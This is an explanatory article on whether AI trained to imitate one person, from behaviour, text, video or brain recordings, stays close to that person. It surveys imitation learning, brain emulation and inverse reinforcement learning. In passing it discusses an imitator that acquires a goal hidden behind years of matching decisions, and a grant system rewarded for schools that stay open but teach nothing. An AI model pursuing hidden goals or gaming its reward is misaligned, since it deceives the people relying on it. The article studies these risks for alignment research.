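# Partial uploads and imitation-based AI: does a system trained to mimic a person stay close to that person?

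## What imitation, emulation and mindspace mean here

A partial upload is a computer system that imitates a particular person and reproduces some, but not all, of that person's mind. It falls between a chatbot that writes in someone's style and a complete upload, the software copy of a whole brain found in science fiction. Chatbots of named individuals already exist, but nobody is close to making a complete upload.

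Suppose Maria has spent fifteen years deciding which applications a charity should fund. She gives engineers every message she wrote in that time, a record of every decision she made, and brain recordings from several hundred hours of reading applications in a scanner. They train a system on this data, and it decides in her place when she goes on leave. Maria is the *original*, the particular human the system learns to imitate. The system is an *imitator*, which means it is trained to do what the original would do in the same circumstances.

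The charity's trustees will want to know whether the system has some of Maria's judgement, and will go on deciding as she would in a year unlike any in the records, or has only learned which applications tend to be approved. Some AI safety researchers face the same uncertainty on a larger scale, because they propose to build powerful AI by imitating a particular human so that the result is close to a human mind. Their critics answer that a system can predict a person very well without resembling her, or that any resemblance will fade as the system learns.

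### Learning from what a person does

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy, or a rule for what to do in each situation, by observing one or more proficient agents. The definition doesn't specify how closely the learner must follow its example. For many engineering jobs, a robot that reaches the same result in a different way is fine. With Maria, how the system reaches the result may matter too, because the aim is to reproduce Maria.

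Behaviour cloning is the simplest method. Engineers split the record into pairs, each containing a situation and the action the person took in it. The system predicts the action from the situation and is corrected slightly whenever it is wrong. This is ordinary supervised learning, which means training on examples that include the right answer. Each answer contains little information, though. In the survey's illustration, a driver turns right at a crossroads, and the system receives only "right", with no indication of how likely the driver was to turn left. Many similar crossroads would reveal the odds, but a hard decision that Maria faced once gives only a yes or no. The method also provides no direct correction *out of distribution*, in situations unlike those in the training data. There the system extrapolates, and nobody has checked the results against what Maria would do.

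Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The system tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes higher-scoring actions more likely, often over thousands or millions of steps. A grant-making system could be trained this way by rewarding it for every funded school that is still open after five years. It might become better than Maria at funding schools that stay open, without picking up any of her habits. But somebody has to write the reward function, and this one would also reward the system for funding schools that stay open but teach nothing.

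Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for the goals, written as a reward function, that would explain it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as a move from "how" an expert acts to "why". Ordinary reinforcement learning can then turn the estimated reward into a policy, including for conditions the expert never met. From Maria's files, such a method might infer that she accepts a weaker plan when the applicants live in the place they mean to serve, and then apply that preference in a country she never dealt with. The inference can be wrong, because more than one set of goals may fit the same record. Some writers on copying people call this method "reverse reinforcement learning".

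### Copying the brain itself

Whole brain emulation starts from the brain rather than from behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, describes scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original when it runs. On their account, the builders need a complete inventory of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts affect one another, but they need not understand how the whole produces thought. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* therefore splits the work into two largely independent problems, getting the scan and turning it into something that runs.

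"Emulation" has a stricter meaning than "simulation" here, and Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference almost mathematically. They describe a system as having an inner state, a rule that turns the current state and inputs into the next state, and an output that depends on the state. A second system simulates the first if it gives nearly the same outputs when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if its update rule is also the same once we translate the states of one system into those of the other.

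They then loosen this. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so even an excellent emulation would soon diverge from its original in the details. They require only that it stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise. A mismatch on a single choice therefore does not show that a copy is bad, since Maria herself might decide a borderline application differently on another day.

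*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps the distinction between simulation and emulation, and classes a language model trained on one person's diary as a simulation. The model can reproduce the person's style and opinions, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent something plausible, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

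Emulation of a human remains far off. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution, even in a worm. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers have fully proofread only 104 neurons among its roughly 16,000 cells. At the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, the neuroscientist John Fiala judged that capturing what is specific to one person's brain would require a model at least detailed enough to include firing neurons and changing synapses. These difficulties are a large part of the appeal of easier routes.

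A *partial brain emulation* reproduces some of a brain's workings without reproducing any whole person, whereas a partial upload is always a partial copy of a particular person. A working model of the human visual cortex, for example, would be a partial brain emulation but not a copy of anyone. Sandberg and Bostrom use the term for models of subsystems or small volumes of tissue. In the safety debate it has a wider and more worrying sense. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that work toward full emulation would first produce partial understandings of how brains produce intelligence, which AI developers could use for other ends.

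### From a full scan to a model built on text

The systems between the scanned brain and the diary model differ in how much of the person they take in. Those closest to the full scan learn from brain recordings as well as behaviour. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and EEG, which picks up electrical activity through the scalp, record the brain too coarsely to resolve single neurons. "Low-res uploads", a term from the 2023 forum question *Shouldn't we just superimitate low-res uploads*, is a fair name for these systems. One reply to the question points to a project for fine-tuning language models on such scans. Maria's imitator is one of these systems.

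Further down, the data come only from outside the body. *Behavior cloning for alignment and immortality* proposes collecting a massive set of first-person video, which would record what people saw and did but not what went on inside them. Below that are methods that use only text. In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) give an existing language model a book-length prompt of facts about a person instead of training it, and the person repeatedly corrects the result. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes a 2026 attempt to recreate Kiriluk, whose brain is in cryopreservation, so he cannot correct the result. The model's maker reports that much of the data is missing, that the model often fails to reproduce memories, and that its behaviour tends to return to Kiriluk's unfinished PhD.

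A partial upload can fall anywhere on this range short of whole brain emulation, as long as it reproduces something of the original person's mind. The lower boundary is less clear than the upper one. A text model with Maria's turns of phrase but none of her judgement imitates her, but it hardly counts as a partial upload. A better text model might count. The range orders systems by the data used to build them, which only roughly indicates how much of the person they reproduce. A commenter on the video proposal, who builds models of himself from text, objects that most video carries very little information and that a written description could replace it.

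### One person, or people in general

Most imitation in present-day AI is not of a particular person. Developers first train large language models to predict text written by many people. In an interview quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls this "training by imitation of humans and the data that they've put on the Internet". The essayist Gwern's *WBE and DRL* (2018) suggests a similar approach with brain data, using recordings from many people to imitate an average brain.

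Sandberg and Bostrom set separate success criteria for "species generic" and "individual" emulations. A species generic emulation must show the full range of human behaviour and learning. An individual emulation must also have activity that resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other brain, and it must keep most of the original brain's memories and skills. They also mention a personalised Turing test, which an emulation passes if people who know the original person cannot tell which of the two is answering.

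Any system that imitates a person should also be compared with other people. Maria's system may agree with her on nine applications in ten because any competent grants officer would decide those nine the same way. To find out whether it has learned what is particular to Maria, one would have to look at the cases where she and her colleagues disagree. In practice, systems often combine imitation of people in general with imitation of one person, because builders start from a general language model and adapt it to that person. *Guardian Angel*, Gwern's 2026 proposal, would adapt a model to its own user, "in the spirit of uploading", so that it takes on that user's values and preferences.

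### Mindspace

*Mindspace* is the set of all possible minds, pictured as a space in which similar minds lie near each other. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) traces the idea to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. The version usually used in AI safety comes from a 2008 essay on the design space of minds by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders.

Yudkowsky maps the space of possible minds and puts all of humanity in a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much from one another. Around the dot is a region of minds cleverer than ours that we would still recognise as people, and around that is a larger region of whatever those minds might grow into. The rest of the map, by far the largest part, contains minds with no such kinship to us. On this view, "artificial intelligence" is no more a natural kind than "everything that isn't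 a duck", and two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia.

He advises distrusting general claims about minds. Even among minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, a claim that all of them do a certain thing has something like two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does it has as many chances to be true. People who feel sure what any mind would do have usually just imagined themselves in its place.

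The argument is sound, but it shows only that many kinds of mind are possible, without showing how likely each one is. Engineers do not pick designs from mindspace at random. Some processes start from human text or a human brain, and researchers disagree about how far that keeps the result within the human region.

Safety researchers came to care about how far an AI is from humans because people leave so much unsaid when they ask things of each other. *Mind design space*, an entry in an online reference on these ideas, notes that one can assume even a complete stranger has ordinary emotions, ordinary senses and a language. Those traits come from the pressures that shaped human ancestors, and a mind with a different origin need not have them. Sotala discusses an example from a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in which someone instructs an AI to stay inside a lead box. Defining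 "this lead box here" rigorously is hard, so one might teach the rule by feedback, as one teaches a child. But children generalise from a few corrections partly because they share a genetic design with their teachers. An AI without that design could fit every correction and still learn a different rule. If distance from humans causes the problem, an obvious approach is to build a system that starts out close to a human.

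In *The space of minds* (2025), Karpathy applies the same picture to current AI systems. He treats animal intelligence as one small cloud in the space of possible minds, and attributes the position of language models to the pressures that formed them: first the imitation of human text, then reinforcement learning on tasks, then selection for what users like. Imitation pulls the models towards people, but the other two pressures do not necessarily do so.

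### Three senses of closeness

Mindspace has no built-in measure of distance, so whether two minds are close depends on what one compares. Arguments about partial uploads use three different comparisons. *Behavioural closeness* is how well the imitator's choices match the original's. *Internal closeness* is how well its representations (inner patterns that stand for things) and processes match. *Closeness in values* is how well its goals match, including in situations that neither has met.

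An imitator could behave like Maria while having little in common with her internally. Suppose that for years she approved almost every application that came with a letter from a certain rural clinic, because the clinic knew which projects reached its patients. The imitator approves the same applications, so its behaviour on past cases is very close to hers. But Maria pictured the district and checked the figures against what she remembered of it, whereas the system responds strongly to the clinic's letterhead.

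Then the clinic changes hands and the new owners start selling letters. Maria stops trusting the letters, but the system keeps approving. That alone does not show that its goals differ from hers, since a system with her goals would do the same if it had no information about the change. Testing for a difference would require giving the system that information. If it still approves, and can evidently use the information in other ways, its training has given it some goal other than helping the patients, and the difference did not show in fifteen years of matching decisions.

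A successor can also be close to a person in some ways and not in others. One that wants exactly what Maria wants, but works from spreadsheets where she works from memory, is close to her in values and less so in internals. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a theory by the researcher Steven Byrnes that divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which picks up almost anything from experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the goals and rewards that shape the learning. If he is right, the reverse is also possible, because a copy could reproduce much of the learning subsystem very accurately, lack the steering subsystem, and pursue something its original would hate.

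All three kinds of closeness also hold only at a given moment. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, assume that a perfect emulation would start with its original's memories, personality and values, then be shaped by its own experiences. Experience would also shape any imitator capable of *continual learning*, which is lasting change in what a system knows and can do while it is in use. Maria, too, will have changed somewhat between making the recordings and returning from a year's leave.

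## Proposals to copy a person from behaviour and brain recordings

Maria's system is hypothetical, but several people have proposed ways to build something like it. They disagree about which recordings to use and whether the result should be a copy of one person or something closer to a human in general.

### Brain signals as extra teaching

In *WBE and DRL*, Gwern describes a "middle way" between training a network from scratch and scanning somebody's brain neuron by neuron. It keeps ordinary deep learning and adds recordings of people as extra supervision. Most discussion of artificial brains in 2018 assumed that engineers would do one or the other, which Gwern calls a false dichotomy, crediting a Reddit commenter, starspawn0, with noticing the alternative. For example, an experienced driver looks at the parts of the road that matter, so a network that learns to predict her gaze need not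 work out from scratch that the child on the kerb is more important than the billboard. EEG from someone listening to music could likewise serve as an additional description of the music.

Gwern sketches a training procedure in which researchers record many people's brains while they view the same set of images. The researchers then adjust a "seed" network slightly so that its internal activity on those images comes closer to one person's, and repeat this for each person in turn. The idea comes from meta-learning, which looks for a starting point from which a network can adapt quickly to any new case, here a new person. The seed network is supposed to capture the generic algorithm that each brain runs in its own version. That would be more useful than imitating an average brain, the goal given in Gwern's summary, because an average would blur the individual brains together.

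Recordings might also capture judgements that people find hard to express as labels, such as a feeling that something is unfair. These judgements could then serve as a reward signal. Gwern was surprised that the early prototypes worked at all, and suspects that a simpler method with more data usually does as well. But he guesses that, in the long run, a network that imitates human brains in general could reach human-level AI well before anyone emulates a whole brain, because its builders would avoid having to scan one.

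Gwern's later proposal, *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, does aim to copy particular people. It uses AUNNs, a type of neural network he had proposed elsewhere. Brain data are fragmented. For example, single-neuron recordings may come from one mouse, EEG from another, and the brain slices for a wiring map from a third. Whole-brain measurements do not resolve individual neurons, and single-neuron recordings cover almost none of the brain. Gwern expects that one giant network trained on all these data would produce nonsense for large regions of the brain.

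So he divides the brain into regions and gives each a module, which learns to reproduce whatever raw data exist for that region. The modules pass compressed summaries to one another, and the combined system is also trained to match the person's global measurements, such as EEG, fMRI or even IQ score. Where nobody knows how two regions connect, training keeps whatever connection reproduces those measurements. Engineers could later replace a module with a realistic simulation of the same region.

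To copy Maria, they would first train this model on as many brains and kinds of recording as possible. They would then add whatever whole-brain data she could supply and scan regions of her brain, starting with the most informative, until the money ran out. Gwern calls the results "few-shot minds". He is betting that human brains share most of their structure, and that what makes someone a particular person depends on a fairly small part of the brain. He points out that people remain themselves through huge changes to most of the brain, but not through damage to certain regions such as the prefrontal cortex.

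If Gwern is right, a few scans might be enough. But the general model would fill in every unscanned region with what is typical of people. Where Maria is unusual, the resulting error would still look human, so only someone who already knew she was unusual in that respect would notice it. Gwern admits to "furiously handwaving" over how to train against the global measurements, and he is unsure whether software can learn to choose the most informative scans.

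### Five years of first-person video

Cameras are much cheaper than scanners. The video proposal, now titled *Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality*, is by the forum writer dev errata. It calls for 1,000 volunteers to wear a camera during all their waking hours for five years. At fourteen hours a day, they would record about 2,900 years of footage, compared with the roughly 200 years used to train Stable Video Diffusion, an open video generator. The small camera would clip to the shirt and be wired to a battery and a cheap computer at the waist. dev errata estimates the total cost at below two million dollars, or less than 2,000 dollars a volunteer.

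The volunteers would share one model, which would predict each person's next actions from all of that person's recorded past. Given Maria's record, it should act like Maria. dev errata also proposes the recordings as an alternative to cryonics, on the view that survival comes in degrees and a person partly survives in an approximate copy.

The argument for video is that text is a poor record of thinking. When Maria writes "declined, budget unrealistic", she leaves out the twenty minutes she spent looking up bus fares and changing her mind twice. Many different processes could have produced those three words, and a network trained only on the words might learn any of them. Video would at least show her looking up the fares. dev errata argues that the more an output reveals about the process behind it, the more easily a predictor can stay accurate in new situations.

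Even so, dev errata concedes that five years of continuous fMRI would be better if anyone could live inside a scanner. Video also leaves more room than whole brain emulation for a copy to go wrong in unfamiliar situations, but dev errata expects the gap to be small enough that any good predictor would have to use algorithms very similar to the brain's. Most of the safety case depends on that expectation, and the post offers no experiment to support it. The clinic's letters are a reason to doubt it, because footage of Maria reading a letter and approving the application might look the same whether she checked the figures from memory or just trusted the letterhead.

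*Can ChatGPT Learn My Life From a Week of First-Person Video?* (2025) describes one small trial in this direction. The author wore a camera headset for 54 hours over a week and generated summaries of the footage by the minute, the hour and the day. The author then used the summaries to fine-tune two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which means training existing models further on a small, specialised set of examples. The models learned basic facts about the wearer but also invented details. Each of dev errata's volunteers would record nearly 500 times as much, and the fine-tuning used text about the video rather than the video itself. The trial also tested what a model could learn about the wearer's life, not whether it would do what the wearer would do.

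### A brain and body in simulation

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of ways neuroscience might help with AI safety, assesses a design called an embodied digital twin, which uses both behaviour and neural recordings. It models a whole animal or person, including the senses, brain and body, and reproduces what the brain does without necessarily reproducing its circuits.

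The builders could begin with a network that predicts how neurons respond to sights and sounds. A second network learns to predict the next moment of neural activity and movement from the moments before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. By itself, the second network can only continue a recording. A living animal's movements change what it sees, and what it sees changes its brain activity. To reproduce this feedback, the builders put the network in control of a simulated body in a simulated world. They then train it further there, because no set of recordings covers everything an animal might encounter.

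Mineault and colleagues allow for a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks that the recordings cover thinly. This stage is risky for anyone who wants a copy of a particular person, because it would reward success at the tasks rather than likeness to that person.

Their standard of success also suits copying a species better than copying an individual. Even a good copy soon diverges from its original in the details, so they suggest testing exact predictions only over short periods, and the general pattern of activity and behaviour over longer ones. They discuss an embodied Turing test, in which a judge watches a virtual beaver and decides whether it behaves like a real one. A twin of Maria could pass a human version of this test even if it behaved like a different person.

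The main obstacle is a shortage of data. Mineault and colleagues found about 100,000 hours of neural recordings in open archives, across all methods and species, whereas dev errata's volunteers would record about 25 million hours of video. The largest share of the neural recordings, by hours, comes from electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients. Most of the single-neuron data come from zebrafish and mice.

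*NeuroAI for AI Safety* estimates that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. If those trends continued, electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons would be commonplace by 2035, and imaging would reach ten million. Models of neural activity have tended to improve by the same amount each time the data are multiplied by a given factor, so even exponential growth in recordings would probably bring only steady improvement. The paper's forum summary compares these doubling times with six to ten months for AI computing power, and describes neuroscience as "fundamentally data-poor".

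Researchers may not need to record every neuron, because neurons do not all vary independently. The analysis found roughly 30 independent patterns of activity in the worm *C. elegans*, about one for every ten neurons, and hundreds in zebrafish, fewer than one for every thousand neurons. The estimates for mice run from about ten thousand to a million, a range too wide to be useful for planning, and the analysis did not extend to humans.

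### The process behind the action

Text and video are much cheaper to collect than brain recordings, so proposals to record brains need to explain why it is worth the trouble. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) gives the most direct answer. Donoso writes B(t) for a person's brain activity over time and A(t) for the person's observable actions. Voluntary actions originate in the brain, so Donoso treats A(t) as a projection of B(t) that keeps only some of its information. A scanner provides B\*(t), an imperfect approximation of B(t).

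It follows that with good enough recordings and decoding, one could in principle recover everything a person writes or says. Donoso calls this the "generative brain principle". There is no need to recover text this way, since it already exists. The hope is that the brain data B\*(t) also contains information missing from the behaviour A(t), and that this information reveals the process that produced the action.

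When Maria chooses a word, her text records only that word, but her brain activity might also reflect how she chose it. Activity in her ventral striatum might reflect how rewarding she expects the word to be, and activity in her ventromedial prefrontal cortex might reflect how confident she is in the argument so far. Another region at the front of the brain might track how reliable the alternatives seem.

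Donoso proposes to add such signals to two existing stages of AI training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. In Donoso's version, the raters also wear an EEG headset or lie in a scanner. For a prompt x and an answer y, training would maximise the average value of

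r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the predicted rating, B is a single number taken from a brain signal related to value, and α sets how much that signal counts. The last term is standard in this kind of training and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference version. In that term, π is the probability the model now gives the answer, π₀ is the probability under the reference version, and β sets the size of the penalty.

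The other method applies to step-by-step reasoning. A scanner records people as they work through a problem. Signals suggesting that a line of thought is unreliable then count against that line of thought when the model considers the same step. Donoso notes that hard problems can take people days, while scanning sessions are short, so the signals may not carry over to long problems.

Donoso treats brain data as a supplement to ordinary training data and is not trying to emulate a particular brain, so neither method would make a partial upload. The result would still resemble an idealised human, ideally with better judgement about what people value.

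Donoso's principle is hard to dispute for B(t), since a complete record of Maria's brain would contain more information about her decisions than the decisions themselves. It's much less certain that B\*(t) contains the extra information in a form that training can use. Donoso acknowledges that brain recordings are noisy and differ from person to person, and that researchers can't simply infer a mental process from activity in a brain region.

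The formula is also hard to apply because training generates far more answers than people could rate in a scanner. B would often have to come from another network that predicts the brain signal, so the model would be learning from predictions rather than recordings. Mineault and colleagues sensibly propose that neural data should be collected on a large scale only if it costs less per bit than behavioural data or reveals something that behaviour cannot.

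### Wyeth's training procedure

In his 2025 plan, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth doesn't believe in "human values" as a target and wants an AI that acts for one particular human. Since nobody can scan that person's brain in full, he proposes having a program gradually learn to copy the person. He doesn't expect ordinary imitation learning with massive networks to be safe, but he claims that some safe version should exist and sets out what it would need.

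The first requirement, which he calls "biometric feature conditioning", is to give the learner brain recordings and other bodily signals along with each situation. Working out the odds of everything Maria might do can take more computation than acting as she would, so a learner trained to predict her might become a sophisticated forecaster that is unlike her. Knowing her brain state narrows the possibilities. If it fully determined what she would do, predicting her would be no harder than simulating her, and there would be less reason for training to produce anything more sophisticated than a simulation.

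But a learner given fresh recordings could detect Maria's decision without modelling how she reached it, because her brain is already preparing the movement just before she clicks "approve". Wyeth proposes supplying older and older recordings as training proceeds. He gives no schedule, but the delay might grow from a tenth of a second to ten seconds and then to an hour. An hour-old recording doesn't show her preparing to click, so the learner has to start from Maria's state at that time and work out how it has changed with everything she has read and thought since, which amounts to simulating her. If the system is to replace her while she is on leave, it must eventually work without any new recordings.

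The older the recording, however, the more of her choices it leaves undetermined, so the original difficulty returns. The plan works only if the learner starts simulating Maria while prediction is easy and keeps doing so as prediction becomes hard. Wyeth hopes that singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn and generalise, will help to show when this happens. He doesn't think the theory has to be complete, as long as the system's abilities don't generalise to new situations much faster than its alignment with the person, because researchers could then try more than once. He also thinks a copy that runs for only twenty seconds could be useful, because it could warn the person that she is about to regret a step in her reasoning.

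Wyeth insists that nobody should apply this procedure to a large pretrained model. Such a model may already know far more than Maria and be able to imitate many other people, so training on her data might only add her to the people it can imitate. A network trained from scratch probably wouldn't start out much cleverer than she is, even if the other precautions were inadequate. When a commenter described copying people with very long prompts, Wyeth replied that fine-tuning a pretrained model was unlikely to produce a copy that generalises properly, and that prompting was worse.

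In a note added at the top of the post, he says the biggest obstacle is that the information given to the learner must entirely *screen off* the outside world. This means that any further information about the world would not improve the learner's predictions of the person. If the learner receives everything that reaches Maria's eyes and ears, it does not need information about what the clinic is really doing, because the clinic can affect her only through what she sees and hears.

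Suppose instead that Maria takes a phone call that the equipment misses, and then rejects the clinic's application. To predict the rejection, the learner has to guess what the caller told her. Training therefore rewards it for learning about clinics and fraud. After enough such gaps, it may become a model of Maria's whole world, with knowledge well beyond hers. Old brain recordings make this worse, because with an hour-old recording the learner has to account for an hour of outside events.

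Engineers can choose to start from scratch or to delay the recordings, but they can't simply choose to capture every influence on a person. Wyeth says the learning would have to take place in "a very carefully constructed environment", and he does not know how difficult this would be. Maria might have to read applications in a sealed room where equipment logs every word and sound. But a more controlled room is less like the places where she would meet something new, and a copy is most likely to fail in those situations. Another commenter similarly objected that machine learning notoriously has trouble with situations unlike its training data. Wyeth thinks the problem is tractable and that both practice and theory are improving, but he reports no trial of the procedure.

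### What one year of recording would yield

A network trained from scratch needs a great deal of data, so it helps to estimate how much one person could provide. If Maria wears her equipment for fourteen hours a day, as in the video proposal, a year gives 5,110 hours, or about 18.4 million seconds. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that a wide range of human behaviour conveys at most 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. At that rate, a year of recording would provide at most 184 million bits, or 23 megabytes.

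The table applies the same arithmetic to other signals, using rates from their survey of published results. The hours of speech and scanning are assumptions.

| Signal | Bits per second | Hours in the year | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in general | 10 | 5,110 | 23 MB |
| Speech | 39 | 730 | 13 MB |
| EEG, used for spelling | 1.31 | 5,110 | 3 MB |
| fMRI, used to decode text | 6.95 | 300 | 0.9 MB |
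| Electrodes in the brain, used to decode speech | 13.33 | 5,110 | 31 MB |

These rows overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The brain rates come from brain-computer interfaces and measure how quickly a decoder can recover what a person sees, hears or is trying to communicate. They don't show how much a recording also reveals about the doubts and rejected alternatives that interest Donoso. The first two rows are also inconsistent, because speech is a kind of behaviour and its rate exceeds the supposed limit. Even if Maria talked through every waking hour, the speech rate would give only about 90 megabytes. Tens of megabytes is a reasonable guess, but the method can't support a more precise one.

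A video file of the year would be much larger, but most of it would show what Maria saw. In Wyeth's plan, the network receives that as input and only has to predict what she does. So about 23 megabytes of behaviour would have to teach the network to read and speak as well as to act like Maria. Her professional judgement is a tiny part of that. If she approves or rejects 400 applications in a year, her decisions contain at most 400 bits, or 50 bytes.

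Pooling recordings from many people would help. At the same rate, dev errata's 1,000 volunteers would provide about 115 gigabytes over five years, and Gwern's modular scheme also relies on learning from many people first. Wyeth's rule against large pretrained models excludes the most convenient form of pooling. A smaller model trained only on recordings of other people might be a compromise, but it too would start with knowledge that Maria lacks.

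### Extracting the person from a model of the world

One commenter on Wyeth's post suggested letting the AI learn about the outside world instead of screening it off. The AI would build a general model of an environment that contains people by predicting what it observes there. Engineers would then extract the part of the model that represents Maria. What the AI learned about physics, psychology and neuroscience would improve its model of her, which would ease the shortage of data.

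The commenter expects other benefits too. An AI that keeps observing the world could keep its model of Maria current when she takes off her sensors, whereas an imitator can lose track of her state of mind. It would also be more natural to ask such an AI how Maria would judge something she has never encountered if she had accurate beliefs about it, because the same model would already represent both her and that thing.

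Finding Maria in the network is a case of *ontology identification*, the unsolved problem of working out which parts of a learned model correspond to the things people care about. There is no particular reason to expect a network to store Maria in one place. If a short list of her habits predicts the charity's decisions well enough, the network might not contain much more of her than that. The AI containing the model could also be far more capable than she is, which Wyeth hoped to prevent by starting from scratch.

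Wyeth considered the suggestion technically harder than imitation and compared it to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to serve a person's goals while still learning what they are. He accepted that an imitator might need something similar later, when it has to ask the person it copies how to act in situations the recordings didn't cover.

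## Proposals to recover a person's goals by inverse reinforcement learning

Wyeth's plan copies how Maria acts and leaves her goals implicit in the copy. The alternative is to infer what she wants and build an agent that pursues it by whatever means work. If she funds clinics so that fewer people die of treatable illness, such an agent might find a vaccination scheme that neither she nor an exact copy of her would have considered.

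The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes this approach in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" problem, an AI system has unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour. Christiano argues that even then, it is hard to find a better policy than the human one the system is learning from.

### The formal problem

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its standard form. They use a Markov decision process, which models an agent moving through a set of states by choosing actions. P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent follows a policy π, and a reward function R assigns a number to each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from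 there on:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s, π(s)) V(s′)

In the inverse problem, the observer knows the states, the actions and the probabilities, sees either π or a sample of the agent's choices, and looks for R. If the agent acts optimally, the action it chooses must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those that any other action leads to. So for every state s and action a:

Σ P(s′|s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

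Any reward function that satisfies all these inequalities is a candidate. Ng and Russell hoped to use the result to model how people and animals learn and to build agents. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they thought a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does. For example, a wish for fewer deaths might account for a whole cabinet of Maria's files.

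Many reward functions pass the test. A reward of zero everywhere passes because it makes both sides zero. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy, and suggest choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. That yields a single answer, but Maria's files contain no evidence that her choices were better than the alternatives by a wide margin.

Later methods mostly assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they usually choose the better action but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(ηQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and η measures how consistently the person follows her preferences. Suppose Maria approves nine in ten applications of one kind and six in ten of another. With η set to 1, the inferred value of approval exceeds that of rejection by 2.2 units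 for the first kind and 0.4 for the second.

### What a complete record leaves open

Even if the observer knows what Maria would do in every state, her reward is still ambiguous. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward value leaves her ranking of outcomes unchanged.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a more troublesome ambiguity, which affects noisily rational agents however rich the data. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

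r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

where E is the average over possible next states. The change adds Φ(s) to the long-run value of every action available in state s, so the agent's choice among those actions stays the same. But the extra terms cancel only while each action keeps the same chances of leading to each state. If a new road changes what a grant to a remote clinic achieves, r and r′ may recommend different grants.

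Watching Maria work in several countries would help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that a reward learned from observed behavior transfers to new environments if the observed environments differ in the right way, even when the data don't fully identify the reward.

The record may also omit something that constrained Maria. If the law stops the charity from funding unregistered groups, and the files don't show who is registered, the method may infer that she dislikes small groups. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel decisions, warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints as well as preferences.

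### One policy, three explanations

So far the observer has assumed that Maria is reasonably good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a reward function R together with a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and has to work out both R and p from it.

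Suppose Maria funds a clinic and rejects a proposal for a statue of its founder. Rejecting an application always has a reward of 0. At least three explanations fit:

| Maria's planner | Reward for funding the clinic | Reward for funding the statue | What a capable agent with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | +1 | −1 | Fund clinics |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | +1 | Fund statues |
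| Indifferent: follows a fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Anything at all |

Each explanation correctly predicts both of Maria's decisions. The same construction works for her entire policy, so more files, even from other countries, cannot distinguish the explanations. The differences matter once somebody gives the inferred reward to an agent with a better planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe another degenerate explanation, in which Maria receives a reward of 1 for following her policy and 0 for doing anything else. An agent with that reward would imitate her decisions, including the bad ones, even though the method was meant to go beyond imitation.

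Their general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is trivial, since the planner can ignore the reward and return the policy. An agent that has to act therefore risks high *regret*, which is the gap between the reward it gets and the most it could have got. Using an earlier result, they show that whatever the agent does, some reward function compatible with the record gives it at least half of the worst possible regret.

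### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit their data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Any explanation of Maria's behaviour can be used to compute her policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent explanation consists of the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

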